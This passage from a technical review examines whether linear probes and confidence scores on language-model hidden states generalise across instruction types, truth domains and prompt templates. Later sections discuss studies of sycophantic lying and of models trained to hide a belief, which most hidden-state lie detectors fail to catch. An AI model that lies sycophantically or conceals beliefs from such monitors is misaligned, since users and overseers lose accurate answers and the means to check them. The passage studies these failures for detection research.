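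Two other results fit this explanation. A probe applied after the model had finished responding scored 0.72 to 0.86 on unseen tasks, no better than one applied before the response began. The finished response determines whether the model complied, so a probe that could detect compliance should have scored higher at that point. When the researchers plotted the hidden states in two dimensions, successes and failures separated clearly for the three keyword instruction types but less clearly for all five types. Models mostly fail to avoid keywords and mostly succeed at the other two keyword instructions, so hidden states that clustered by instruction type would also appear to cluster by success and failure. Reporting AUROC on unseen tasks for each type separately would show whether this explanation is right.

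*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) controls for this kind of shortcut in a study of world action models, which carry out instructions by acting in a scene. The two models it compared succeeded 11.1% and 47.8% of the time, so a probe could have predicted success just by detecting which model was acting. After adjusting for this difference, higher probe scores were still associated with more success. The result is encouraging for probes in general, but world action models are too different from chat assistants for it to count as a replication.

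### More instruction types

Four instruction types are a small sample for learning what compliance has in common across types, so Heo and colleagues repeated the test with more. They report 25 types in the main text but describe 23 in the appendix, in eight categories with 20 tasks each, and say there that they left out instructions that combine several requirements. The average AUROC on unseen types remained between 0.44 and 0.57.

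Behind those averages, scores for individual categories range from 0.12 to 0.94. The most extreme scores depend on very few responses. Mistral had an AUROC of 0.94 on the instruction to avoid commas, but it followed that instruction only 6% of the time. That is about one success in 20 tasks, so the score mostly reflects how that one response ranked. Llama-2-13B's score of 0.28 on letter case is more reliable, because IFEval has three letter-case types, which would make about 60 prompts, and the model followed 70% of them. On these prompts the probe tended to rank failures above successes, so relying on it would have been worse than picking at random.

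The larger experiment makes it less likely that the problem was just a shortage of types, but doesn't rule this out. In the artificial string-editing task described earlier, small models needed around 400 different rules before they could apply a new one. A probe is much simpler than these models and has a different task, but 23 types with 20 tasks each is still a small sample.

### Steering the model and rewording the prompt

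A probe can predict success from a feature that has no influence on the model's behaviour. To test for influence, Heo and colleagues changed the hidden state directly, a technique called steering or representation engineering. They took the probe's weights as a direction $D$ and moved the last-layer state towards success just before the model responded,

$$R_{\text{updated}} = R_{\text{original}} + \alpha D,$$

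with the strength $\alpha$ chosen on a tenth of the data.

Success rose from 57% to 59% for Llama-2-7B, from 61% to 65% for Llama-2-13B, from 58% to 64% for Mistral and from 71% to 74% for Phi-3. Among successful responses, the share that GPT-4 rated highly as answers to the task stayed the same or rose by up to three points. Moving the state in random directions lowered success by two to eight points.

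The direction seems to have a small effect. The comparison with random directions exaggerates it, because a random push harms performance. The researchers also fitted $D$ on their test prompts, and they note that results were slightly worse when they used separate prompts. Phi-3's success rates for the five types average 65%, more than five points below its stated starting rate of 71%, a gap larger than its gain. When the researchers pushed Phi-3 and Mistral towards failure, success fell only two to three points further than with a random push, a difference they describe as not significant. The paper does not test steering on an instruction type that the probe had not seen.

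To find out what the probe's direction represents, Heo and colleagues altered each of 20 prompts with forbidden keywords in three ways: they replaced the task with a more familiar one, made the instruction easier, or had GPT-4 reword the whole prompt. They made five versions of each alteration, averaged the hidden states, and measured how closely the change from the original prompt aligned with the direction. In both Llama models, the change from rewording aligned most closely. They infer that the direction has more to do with phrasing than with difficulty, and that this explains why models fail clear instructions and why rewording a prompt can help.

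The inference goes well beyond what was measured. The test covered one instruction type and did not check whether the reworded prompts that moved towards success were followed more often. Some rewordings may also have changed the request. In the paper's example, an instruction to include "coding, Python, computer, experience" becomes one to include "coding, Python, computer, or experience". The result would also make sense if the probe identifies instruction types by their wording, which changes when the prompt is reworded but not when the task is swapped.

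### Why new instruction types are hard

Heo and colleagues used a linear probe, and a more flexible classifier might find a common signal that a linear probe misses. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks for predicting a model's success before it responds. Under ordinary decoding, the networks did no better or only marginally better. When GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, was set to reason at length, a network reached an AUROC of 0.76 in one test, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. But the networks deteriorated more than the linear probes when predicting the model's success rate over repeated attempts. A linear probe may therefore be a poor choice for a reasoning model, but it probably wasn't the main problem for the four older models, which answered directly.

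Compliance with one instruction may also have little in common with compliance with another. A model must suppress a forbidden word whenever it would come naturally, but to end with a given phrase, it must recall the phrase and then stop. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) offers indirect support. In Qwen3 models of five sizes, turning on reasoning mode consistently lowered compliance with instructions about the language of the response, left compliance with placeholder counts about the same or improved it, and had mixed effects on forbidden words. If these failures had a single cause, reasoning should have affected them similarly.

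The most direct evidence comes from Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*. They trained probes to tell correct from incorrect responses on nine tasks, ranging from word counts and JSON to sentiment and formality, in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Specialist probes, each trained on one task, averaged 76%, 75% and 71% accuracy in the three models, compared with 72%, 68% and 63% for a general probe trained on all nine. When they edited the hidden states to remove the information that the general probe used, most specialist probes were barely affected. Some specialist probes did transfer to other tasks. In Llama, for example, the topic probe was 78% to 87% accurate on sentiment and forbidden words. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models draw on partly shared skills and have no universal mechanism for checking constraints.

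Rocchetti and Ferrara also found that accuracy stayed near 0.5 until the response began. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that a model's internal state predicts its success in advance, because the two experiments aren't comparable. Rocchetti and Ferrara took many of their responses from existing datasets. A model's state before it processes text it didn't write can't show whether that text will satisfy the prompt, so probes should be at chance on those responses even if the state does predict the model's own success.

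Of the possible explanations, model size has the least evidence for or against it. The largest model in the original experiment has 13 billion parameters, and Rocchetti and Ferrara's largest has 8 billion. Their general probe did best in that model, but three models from different families are not enough to establish a trend. As of October 2026, no one appears to have directly replicated the IFEval-simple experiment on larger or newer models.

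### Judging a finished response

Methods for estimating a model's uncertainty mostly come from question answering, and some do not suit instruction following. One common method samples several answers and treats differences in meaning as a sign of doubt. But "Regular exercise strengthens muscles" and "Regular exercise reduces stress" differ in meaning, and both can satisfy the same instruction. Heo and colleagues therefore left out such methods and compared six others, along with a linear probe, on the same four models.

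On IFEval, with each model judging its own responses, the six methods had average AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.61. Sequence probability, the total probability of the response, scored highest. It falls as a response gets longer, and Llama-2-7B's correct responses averaged 241 tokens while its incorrect ones averaged 298, so sequence probability could distinguish failures partly by their length. Length is not a dependable clue, because correct responses were often longer under some instructions, such as those about keywords.

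Task quality was a second complication. On a scale of 0 to 9, Llama-2-7B gave an average of 7.4 to good answers that broke the instruction and 7.0 to poor answers that followed it. The prompt's wording may be partly responsible, because it asked the model to rate "overall performance", which includes the quality of the résumé.

Llama-2-7B's errors were also subtler than Llama-2-13B's, which made it harder for the smaller model to judge its own responses. When GPT-4 scored how well responses followed their instructions, it rated Llama-2-13B's failures 1.1 points below its successes, but Llama-2-7B's only 0.5 points below.

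To separate these factors, Heo and colleagues had GPT-4 write three responses of similar length for each prompt: one correct, one completely wrong and one slightly wrong. If the instruction was to include the keywords "friends" and "Hanson" in a résumé, the slightly wrong version included only "Hanson". They kept only responses that GPT-4 rated highly as answers to the task and gave all four models the same responses to judge. A second set, called Realistic, passed the same quality filter but contained responses that five language models had produced naturally, so their lengths varied.

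The separation was good but imperfect. In the paper's example, the prompt specifies five years of experience but the completely wrong résumé claims ten, so that résumé fails at the task as well as the instruction. Response lengths were close overall, but in the letter-case category correct responses averaged 230 tokens and wrong ones 291.

The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the four models. Each figure is an average over instruction categories.

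| Method | What it measures | Completely wrong | Slightly wrong | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | The model's rating from 0 to 9 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.48–0.53 |
| p(true) | Probability of choosing "(A) Follow instructions" | 0.45–0.56 | 0.44–0.48 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Normalised p(true) | The same, divided by the total probability of A and B | 0.54–0.72 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.51–0.56 |
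| Perplexity | Average improbability of the tokens | 0.58–0.62 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.42–0.52 |
| Sequence probability | Probability of the whole response | 0.42–0.48 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Mean token entropy | Average spread of the next-token predictions | 0.43–0.57 | 0.46–0.57 | 0.46–0.51 |
| Linear probe | Middle-layer hidden state | 0.72–0.79 | 0.51–0.58 | 0.61–0.72 |

The probe was best at detecting responses that ignored the instruction completely, and one of the two better self-assessment methods came second. Larger models were not consistently better at self-assessment. Mistral-7B gave more accurate ratings than Llama-2-13B, and Phi-3, the smallest of the four, did best on normalised p(true).

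When the error was slight, almost every result was close to chance. The best was 0.62, for Phi-3 with normalised p(true), and probes at other layers did no better. Failing to detect slight errors is more worrying, because a user is likely to notice a résumé with neither keyword but may overlook one that lacks only "friends". Sequence probability, the best of the six on natural responses, scored below chance on completely wrong responses once response lengths were similar, which confirms that it had mainly been measuring length.

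### How much better is the probe?

The probe had an advantage over the other methods because it was the only one trained on labelled examples from the same set. GPT-4 wrote the wrong responses on request, and these may have other recognisable features that a probe could learn without learning to judge compliance. Training a probe on GPT-4's responses and testing it on the Realistic set would show how much this matters, but the paper reports no such test.

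On natural responses, the probe's lead depends partly on very small samples. The Realistic set has only 12 responses to instructions about language, so about four would fall in the 30% held out for testing. The probe scored a perfect 1.00 in this category for three of the four models. Without the category, its averages fall from 0.61–0.72 to 0.59–0.68, and it remains clearly ahead of sequence probability only for Phi-3.

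The category scores for the six untrained methods also look wrong. Llama-2-7B's responses on IFEval averaged 49 tokens when it avoided commas and 246 when it did not. Sequence probability should separate these two groups very well, yet the paper reports an AUROC of only 0.57 for it. The scores also change less and less from one category to the next, as they would if each row included all the data from the rows above it. If that happened, the averages are approximate, but probably close enough to support the main finding about slight errors. The category scores are too unreliable to support conclusions drawn from them, such as Heo and colleagues' suggestion that models recognise their own failures to avoid punctuation.

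### Fixed instructions and open-ended users

A deployer might attach the same few instructions to every request, such as a required closing sentence and a list of banned words, while users bring new tasks. The IFEval-simple results are some evidence that a probe fitted on the model's past failures would still rank these requests usefully by risk of failure. If the probe's scores for successes and failures are roughly normal with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 means a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of successes would catch 23% to 51% of failures.

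Before using the probe, the deployer should compare it with a record of how often the model breaks each instruction, which takes much less work to produce. That record may work just as well when there are several instructions, but it cannot rank requests that share one instruction because it gives them all the same score. The probe may not be able to rank them either, so the deployer needs to measure AUROC separately for each instruction. The deployer also needs to test the threshold separately, since both papers report only AUROC and not error rates at a fixed cut-off on new tasks.

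A program could check whether a model followed any of the instructions in these experiments, so a detector would be more useful for instructions like the one in Heo and colleagues' example, where a counselling assistant must avoid potentially traumatic topics. Neither paper tests such instructions.

A deployer whose users write their own instructions cannot assume that the probe will work on those instructions. In the five-type experiment, the best average AUROC on unseen types at any layer was 0.58. Under the same assumptions, a probe with that AUROC would catch about 9% of failures at a 5% false positive rate, while flagging requests at random would catch 5%. For some instructions the probe's ranking may even be reversed, and the deployer could not identify them without labelled examples of each. Failures may also be more common on unfamiliar instructions, as Pyatkin and colleagues found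 with IFBench. The deployer could extend the probe to more kinds of instruction by labelling examples of them, but training on about 20 types did not make it work on a new one.

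## Truth probes across tasks and prompt templates

A compliance probe may fail on new instruction types because obeying one instruction has little in common with obeying another. Truth seems more likely to have a common signal, since statements as different as "Paris is in France" and "37 + 15 = 52" are both true. If a model represented truth along a single direction in its hidden states, a probe trained on a few hundred statements about cities would also detect errors in arithmetic or biology. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether such a direction exists.

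### The case for one direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote simple statements from fixed templates, covering the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons of numbers. They ran them through LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and recorded the hidden state at the end of each statement. Besides logistic regression, they used a probe that needs no fitting. Its direction is the average state for true statements minus the average for false ones,

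$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") labelled the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy.

A truth probe could succeed by detecting probable text, since true statements are usually more probable than false ones. In negated statements, however, truth and probability can conflict. France is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the statement false. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets with this conflict, so the truth probes must detect something other than probability.

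Marks and Tegmark also added the direction to the hidden states of false statements and measured how far the model's verdict moved towards the one it gives true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction from statements about cities and their negations moved the verdict 85% of the way, but a direction from likely and unlikely text with no truth value moved it 70% of the way. The test used Spanish translations, where truth and probability almost coincide, so the 85% is weaker evidence about truth than it appears.

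A model could plausibly form such a direction because telling true statements from false ones can help it predict what comes next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false along a line.

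### Why negation reverses a probe

In the first well-known failure, Levinstein and Herrmann found that an earlier truth classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, broke down on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark found a similar problem with numerical comparisons. In their 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements.

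*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) provides a useful baseline for that result. A classifier that saw only the wording of "larger than" statements scored 0% on "smaller than" statements, presumably because the correct label for the same two numbers is reversed. The difference-of-averages probe scored 7% in the 13-billion-parameter model, close to what wording alone would give, and 55% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

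Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversal with two directions. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and let $\mu_i$ be the average hidden state for topic $i$. They approximate each hidden state as

$$\hat{a} = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in every statement, while $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. In affirmative statements, true and false differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$, so a difference-of-averages probe trained on them learns $t_G + t_P$. In negated statements they differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$, and the gap in the probe's scores is

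$$2\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = 2\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right).$$

A probe trained only on affirmative statements also works on negated ones if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$. If the two vectors are equally long, it performs at chance on negated statements, and if $t_P$ is longer, it scores false negated statements above true ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements removes the problem because the contributions of $t_P$ cancel.

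Bürger and colleagues trained a lie detector on affirmative and negated statements about six topics, mainly using LLaMA3-8B. It was 93.9% accurate on topics left out of training, no better than logistic regression (94.6%). In role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, the detector was 94% accurate and logistic regression 79%. The role-play test used 49 lies and 55 truthful replies. The researchers had generated 208 responses but dropped all the ambiguous ones, which a deployed detector would also encounter.

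These successes also mostly concern how well probes rank true statements above false ones. Marks and Tegmark centred their data on its own average and used a cut-off of zero, which suits test sets with equal numbers of true and false statements. Bürger and colleagues learned a cut-off instead, and found that affirmative and negated statements need slightly different ones.

### Where transfer between tasks fails

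Orgad and colleagues trained probes on a wide range of question-answering datasets and found that the probes generally did not transfer between them. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had Qwen 2.5 7B and two other small models answer questions from seven datasets, graded the answers with a language model, and trained a probe on each dataset to separate right answers from wrong ones. The probes transferred among three general-knowledge datasets but transferred poorly between general knowledge, biology and mathematics.

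Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Azizian and colleagues call this near-orthogonal, but that overstates the separation. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.3 is a substantial overlap. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower similarities across three benchmarks and five models, with most pairs under 0.17 and none above 0.31. Azizian and colleagues also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and most pairs of these shared fewer than 15% of their remaining dimensions. This is weaker evidence that the probes rely on different information than it appears, because such a penalty selects more or less arbitrarily among dimensions that carry the same information.

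The two camps also measured different things. Marks and Tegmark study whether a statement the model reads is true, and they explicitly exclude correct question answering. Azizian and colleagues study whether the model's own answer is right. When a model answers wrongly because it lacks the fact, its hidden state may contain nothing that marks the answer as false. A probe then has to rely on signs of difficulty or doubt, which could easily differ between biology and arithmetic. The failures of answer probes are therefore evidence against using one probe as a general error detector, but only indirect evidence against a truth direction.

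### Nine tasks and every layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used statements that the model reads and made them progressively harder to check. They wrote nine sets of statements and trained a separate probe at each layer of four instruction-tuned models, two Llama and two Gemma, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

| Task | Example of a true statement (some reworded) |
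|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| Double counting, six cities | Of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin and Boston, exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece. |
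| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. |

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes for the first four tasks became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. Probes for arithmetic and for longer lists of cities peaked only in later layers, probably because the model has to compute something before the hidden state can reflect whether the statement is right.

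What a probe learns also depends on the layer. A probe trained on single facts was nearly perfect on other single facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, its AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. By the middle layers it handled negation well. Bürger's two directions account for this change. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10%, and the formula predicts a reversal in this case. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth.

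A developer who chose a layer only by its accuracy on single facts could have picked layer 4, because that test doesn't distinguish it from layer 20. Testing a few negated statements as well would have shown the difference.

Probes trained on easier tasks did poorly on harder ones, even at a late layer. At layer 25, a probe trained on counting two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on counting five, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The hidden states therefore contain information about whether the count is right that the two-city probe mostly misses. But the two-city task need not involve counting, since a model can simply check whether both cities are in France. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list from two cities to three, the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on the same list length dropped from about 1.0 to near 0.8, and longer lists lowered it only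 slightly more. The two-city probe probably failed to transfer from looking up facts to counting them.

Probes trained on two-operation sums scored below 0.65 on three-operation sums. Under one prompt, however, even a probe trained on three-operation sums scored only 0.59, so there was little for any probe to detect. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could distinguish correct sums from incorrect ones, so the models may not have computed the result by the end of the statement. Harder statements are also longer, and the experiment does not separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

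### When the prompt asks for a verdict

The prompts so far contained only the statements. Poulis and colleagues then put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and trained new probes at the last token. For the three simplest factual tasks, the new probes' directions were almost at right angles to the earlier ones. But the directions for differently worded questions, such as one asking whether the statement was "TRUE or FALSE", were closely aligned with each other.

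They also applied the old probes to hidden states from the new prompt. Arithmetic probes lost some accuracy. Probes for single facts and negated facts dropped sharply at certain layers, and counting probes lost a lot of accuracy across layers. A deployer can therefore make a probe less accurate by adding a line to a prompt template, even if the statements it classifies stay the same.

The control experiments suggest that the question is only part of the cause. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference, but removing the "Answer" cue while keeping the question brought the directions back close to the original ones. Keeping the cue and replacing the question with "Green table running bright." also shifted the directions in most layers, although less. One explanation is that the hidden state after "Answer:" mainly represents the model's next word. Marks and Tegmark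 had found such states at the end of a similar prompt, and decoding them directly into text gave words like "true" and "TRUE". If so, a probe trained there detects the answer the model is about to give, while a probe at the end of a bare statement detects whatever the model represents about the statement without being asked to judge it.

This would also explain why the question improved some transfers. If every task ends in the same yes-or-no verdict, a probe for that verdict should work on every task where the model gets the verdict right. Without the question, a probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks, and a probe trained on two-operation sums did poorly. With a general question about truth or correctness, they scored 1.0 and 0.96 respectively. In the Gemma models, the gain appeared in transfers from the counting tasks to the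 simple facts instead. No template made probes transfer well to the harder counting tasks in any of the four models.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth rather than the difficulty of the task. They collected statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethical judgements, and tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than Poulis and colleagues used. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the others. For example, probes trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

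That is good evidence of a shared signal, because these probes were trained without examples from the kind they were tested on. The test was fairly easy, though. A language model wrote the statements and their false versions for four of the five kinds, which could have given them a common style. A change of topic alone doesn't seem to prevent transfer, even in tiny models. *Rift* (2026) found that a deception probe transferred perfectly between geography, science and history in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but it did not test transfer between formats.

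The probes failed on two kinds of lying. To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a biography that described the user as an expert who had already chosen an answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer, which happened 8.5% of the time. In the honest comparison cases, the user had chosen the model's original answer. The model therefore agreed with the user in both sets of cases, so a probe could not tell them apart by detecting agreement. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

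Poulis's results suggest caution here. The probe might do badly on these answers even when nobody is lying, since "I believe the best answer is (D)" is much harder to check than "Paris is in France". Testing the probe on the same science questions with true and false answers, but without the biography, would separate the effects of format and sycophancy.

In the second set, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted, the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A false statement now does what the user asked, so the researchers label the true statements as lies. A probe that tracked factual truth would score close to 0 on these labels, and one that tracked honesty towards the user would score close to 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the probe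 is for. Marks and Tegmark had excluded such cases from their definition of truth, treating a false answer given on request as compliance.

### Base models and chat models

The post-training that turns a base model into a chat model may make sycophancy harder to detect. Ying and colleagues compared base and chat versions of several models. Probes trained on four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. They infer that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods, and suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

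The Llama results give the first claim fair support. In the Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the researchers penalised large weights much more heavily than in their main experiments. The second claim is speculative, since they did not test whether changing the geometry changes how often a model gives in to a user. Even a probe that scores 0.74 would be a weak detector. But a developer who fits a probe on a base model, or on an earlier version of a chat model, has reason to retest it after further training.

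### What Mahalanobis cosine similarity measures

Ying and colleagues argue that earlier work misjudged how similar truth directions are because ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension equally. A model's hidden states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. If two probes differ only along a direction in which the states barely vary, the difference has no effect on their decisions. The researchers therefore weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ of the hidden states in the target data:

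$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{\langle w_A, w_B\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle w_A, w_A\rangle\,\langle w_B, w_B\rangle}}, \qquad \text{where } \langle u, v\rangle = u^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\text{test}}\,v.$$

Suppose hidden states consisted of only two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) would have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, which makes them look nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine would be 0.995, because the first number produces almost all the variation in both probes' outputs and both probes give it the same weight.

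This measure explained nearly all the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another ($R^2 = 0.98$, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine). The ordinary cosine was near zero for most of Ying's pairs, including some that transferred almost perfectly, so orthogonality between two probes does not show that they detect different things.

However, a deployer cannot use the formula to forecast how well the old probe will work in a new domain. The formula requires the covariance of the target data, which must be estimated from a sample of new inputs, and $w_B$, a probe trained on labelled examples from the target domain. Anyone who has those examples can run the old probe on them and measure its AUROC directly.

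The near-perfect fit is also less surprising than it seems. The expression is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data, since its numerator is the covariance of those scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The target probe separates true from false almost perfectly in its own domain, so another probe whose scores correlate strongly with the target probe's must also do well there, and one whose scores are unrelated must be close to chance.

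### Absent, or merely not found

A probe trained on one domain can fail on another because the two share no signal, or because they share one but the training data did not favor it over a local shortcut. Negation is an example of the second case. The hidden states contain the direction $t_G$, but affirmative statements alone cannot distinguish it from $t_G + t_P$. A failed transfer between two datasets does not show which of the two causes is responsible.

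Ying and colleagues tested whether a general truth direction exists by training one probe on all their domains together, including both kinds of lying. It performed about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on a single domain fails to recover it.

The conclusion does not quite follow. Suppose true and false states differ by $\delta_A$ in one domain and by $\delta_B$ in another, and the two vectors are at right angles, so the domains have nothing in common. The direction $w = \delta_A + \delta_B$ still works in both, because

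$$w\cdot\delta_A = \lVert\delta_A\rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad w\cdot\delta_B = \lVert\delta_B\rVert^2.$$

A joint probe can combine local detectors because it has thousands of dimensions to work with. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up separately trained probes works about as well as training on all seven datasets at once, and they took this as evidence that the directions are separate. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general direction could be such a combination, after finding that it didn't help steer a model. Pushing Llama-8B along most of the domain-specific directions made it slightly more confident in correct answers, while pushing it along the general one made it slightly less confident.

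They also found directions that work in only one domain. After removing the directions that work everywhere, and then those shared by some of the domains, they could still train probes that were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others. They think directions of every degree of generality coexist, which fits the evidence better than either extreme. The five kinds of truth share a good deal with one another but less with sycophantic lying, and joint training cannot show how much they share with it.

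A stricter test is to train a probe on many domains and leave out the target domain. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six datasets, and these did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. A more flexible classifier, which could route each input to one of 16 small networks, did no better. Six datasets may be too few. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024; a different group from the Liu and colleagues who tested out-of-distribution detectors on LLaMA) trained probes on more than 40. Ying and colleagues report that in that study, probes trained on a single dataset lost around 25% of their accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on the varied set transferred robustly across tasks. Poulis and colleagues more cautiously describe the result as an improvement. This resembles the result of the string-editing experiments, in which models learned to apply new rules only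 after training on enough different ones.

If no common signal exists, anyone deploying a probe needs labelled examples from every new kind of input, and a bigger training set will not help with the next one. If the signal exists but narrow training misses it, more varied training data should help even on domains that nobody has labelled. There is good evidence for this second view when probes judge factual statements. When they judge a model's own answers, the evidence is mixed, and results seem to depend on how many datasets go into training. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, did worse than chance on a dataset of hallucinated answers (AUROC 0.18 to 0.47), although a probe fitted to that dataset reached 0.99.

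### When the signal itself fades

A third possibility is that the hidden states no longer separate true statements from false ones. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested for this by retraining the probe after every change to the text. If a probe trained and tested on misspelled statements does badly, poor transfer cannot be the cause. They altered statements from four datasets by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models from four families.

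On the simplest dataset, Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.96. When the statements were altered with typos, punctuation changes or Yoda's word order, separation fell in proportion to how improbable the altered text was under the model. Larger models were not more robust. Among those compared, separation declined fastest in Llama 3.1 70B and slowest in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3. The rates are hard to interpret because the paper gives two different slopes, −1.76 and −0.53, for what appears to be the same model and probe on MMLU.

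Negation caused no loss once the researchers retrained their non-linear probe on negated statements. This supports the view that Levinstein and Herrmann had found a fault in the trained classifier, not in the model's representation. Translation was more damaging, even though the translated text was no less probable. Bürger and colleagues' detector lost only a few points on German, but a native speaker had checked those translations. Haller and colleagues used machine translation, so some of their loss could come from translations that changed the facts.

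Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge depends on the input's superficial resemblance to their training text. A milder reading is that models have trouble parsing badly garbled sentences. The decline was just as steep when the researchers used only questions that the model answers correctly, but the model had answered those questions in their original, clean form, so this result doesn't rule out the milder reading. Either way, training a probe on more varied data can't help it find a signal that the hidden state doesn't contain.

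Results on bigger and newer models are mixed. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with up to a trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hide a belief, every detector that relied on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the model's written reasoning still did well, with 82% balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had chosen the models by confirming the hidden belief in that same reasoning.

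## Confidence scores and statistical guarantees when the task changes

Training a truth probe requires labelled examples and access to a model's hidden states. A deployer who has neither can prompt the model to state its confidence, or use the probabilities it assigns to the words it generates. Many of these confidence scores involve no training, so they cannot overfit to one task as a probe can. But answers given with 90% confidence may be correct more often on trivia questions than on logic puzzles, or the reverse.

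### How to measure confidence

The confidence score that takes the least compute is the probability of the whole response. It measures confidence in a particular wording, so when a model can phrase a fact in many ways, each version gets a low probability even if the model's confidence in the fact is high.

Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when prompted for one. It works with any chat model, including those whose owners don't reveal token probabilities. A related method, P(True), prompts the model with its own answer and a question about whether that answer is true, then uses the probability of the word "True" as the confidence score.

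Other methods ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, groups the sampled answers by meaning. If $P(C_m)$ is the share of the samples' total probability that falls in group $m$, the score is

$$U = -\sum_m P(C_m)\log P(C_m).$$

Semantic entropy is zero when every sample means the same thing and about 1.6 when the samples fall into five equally probable groups by meaning. It is also zero when a model makes the same mistake every time, so it misses consistent errors.

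Learned correctness predictors include the answer probes in the previous section, which read hidden states. Others read output probabilities, or both.

### Self-knowledge before and after post-training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. This predictor partly generalised to new tasks but was poorly calibrated on them, an early example of confidence scores whose ranking of questions transfers better than their probability values.

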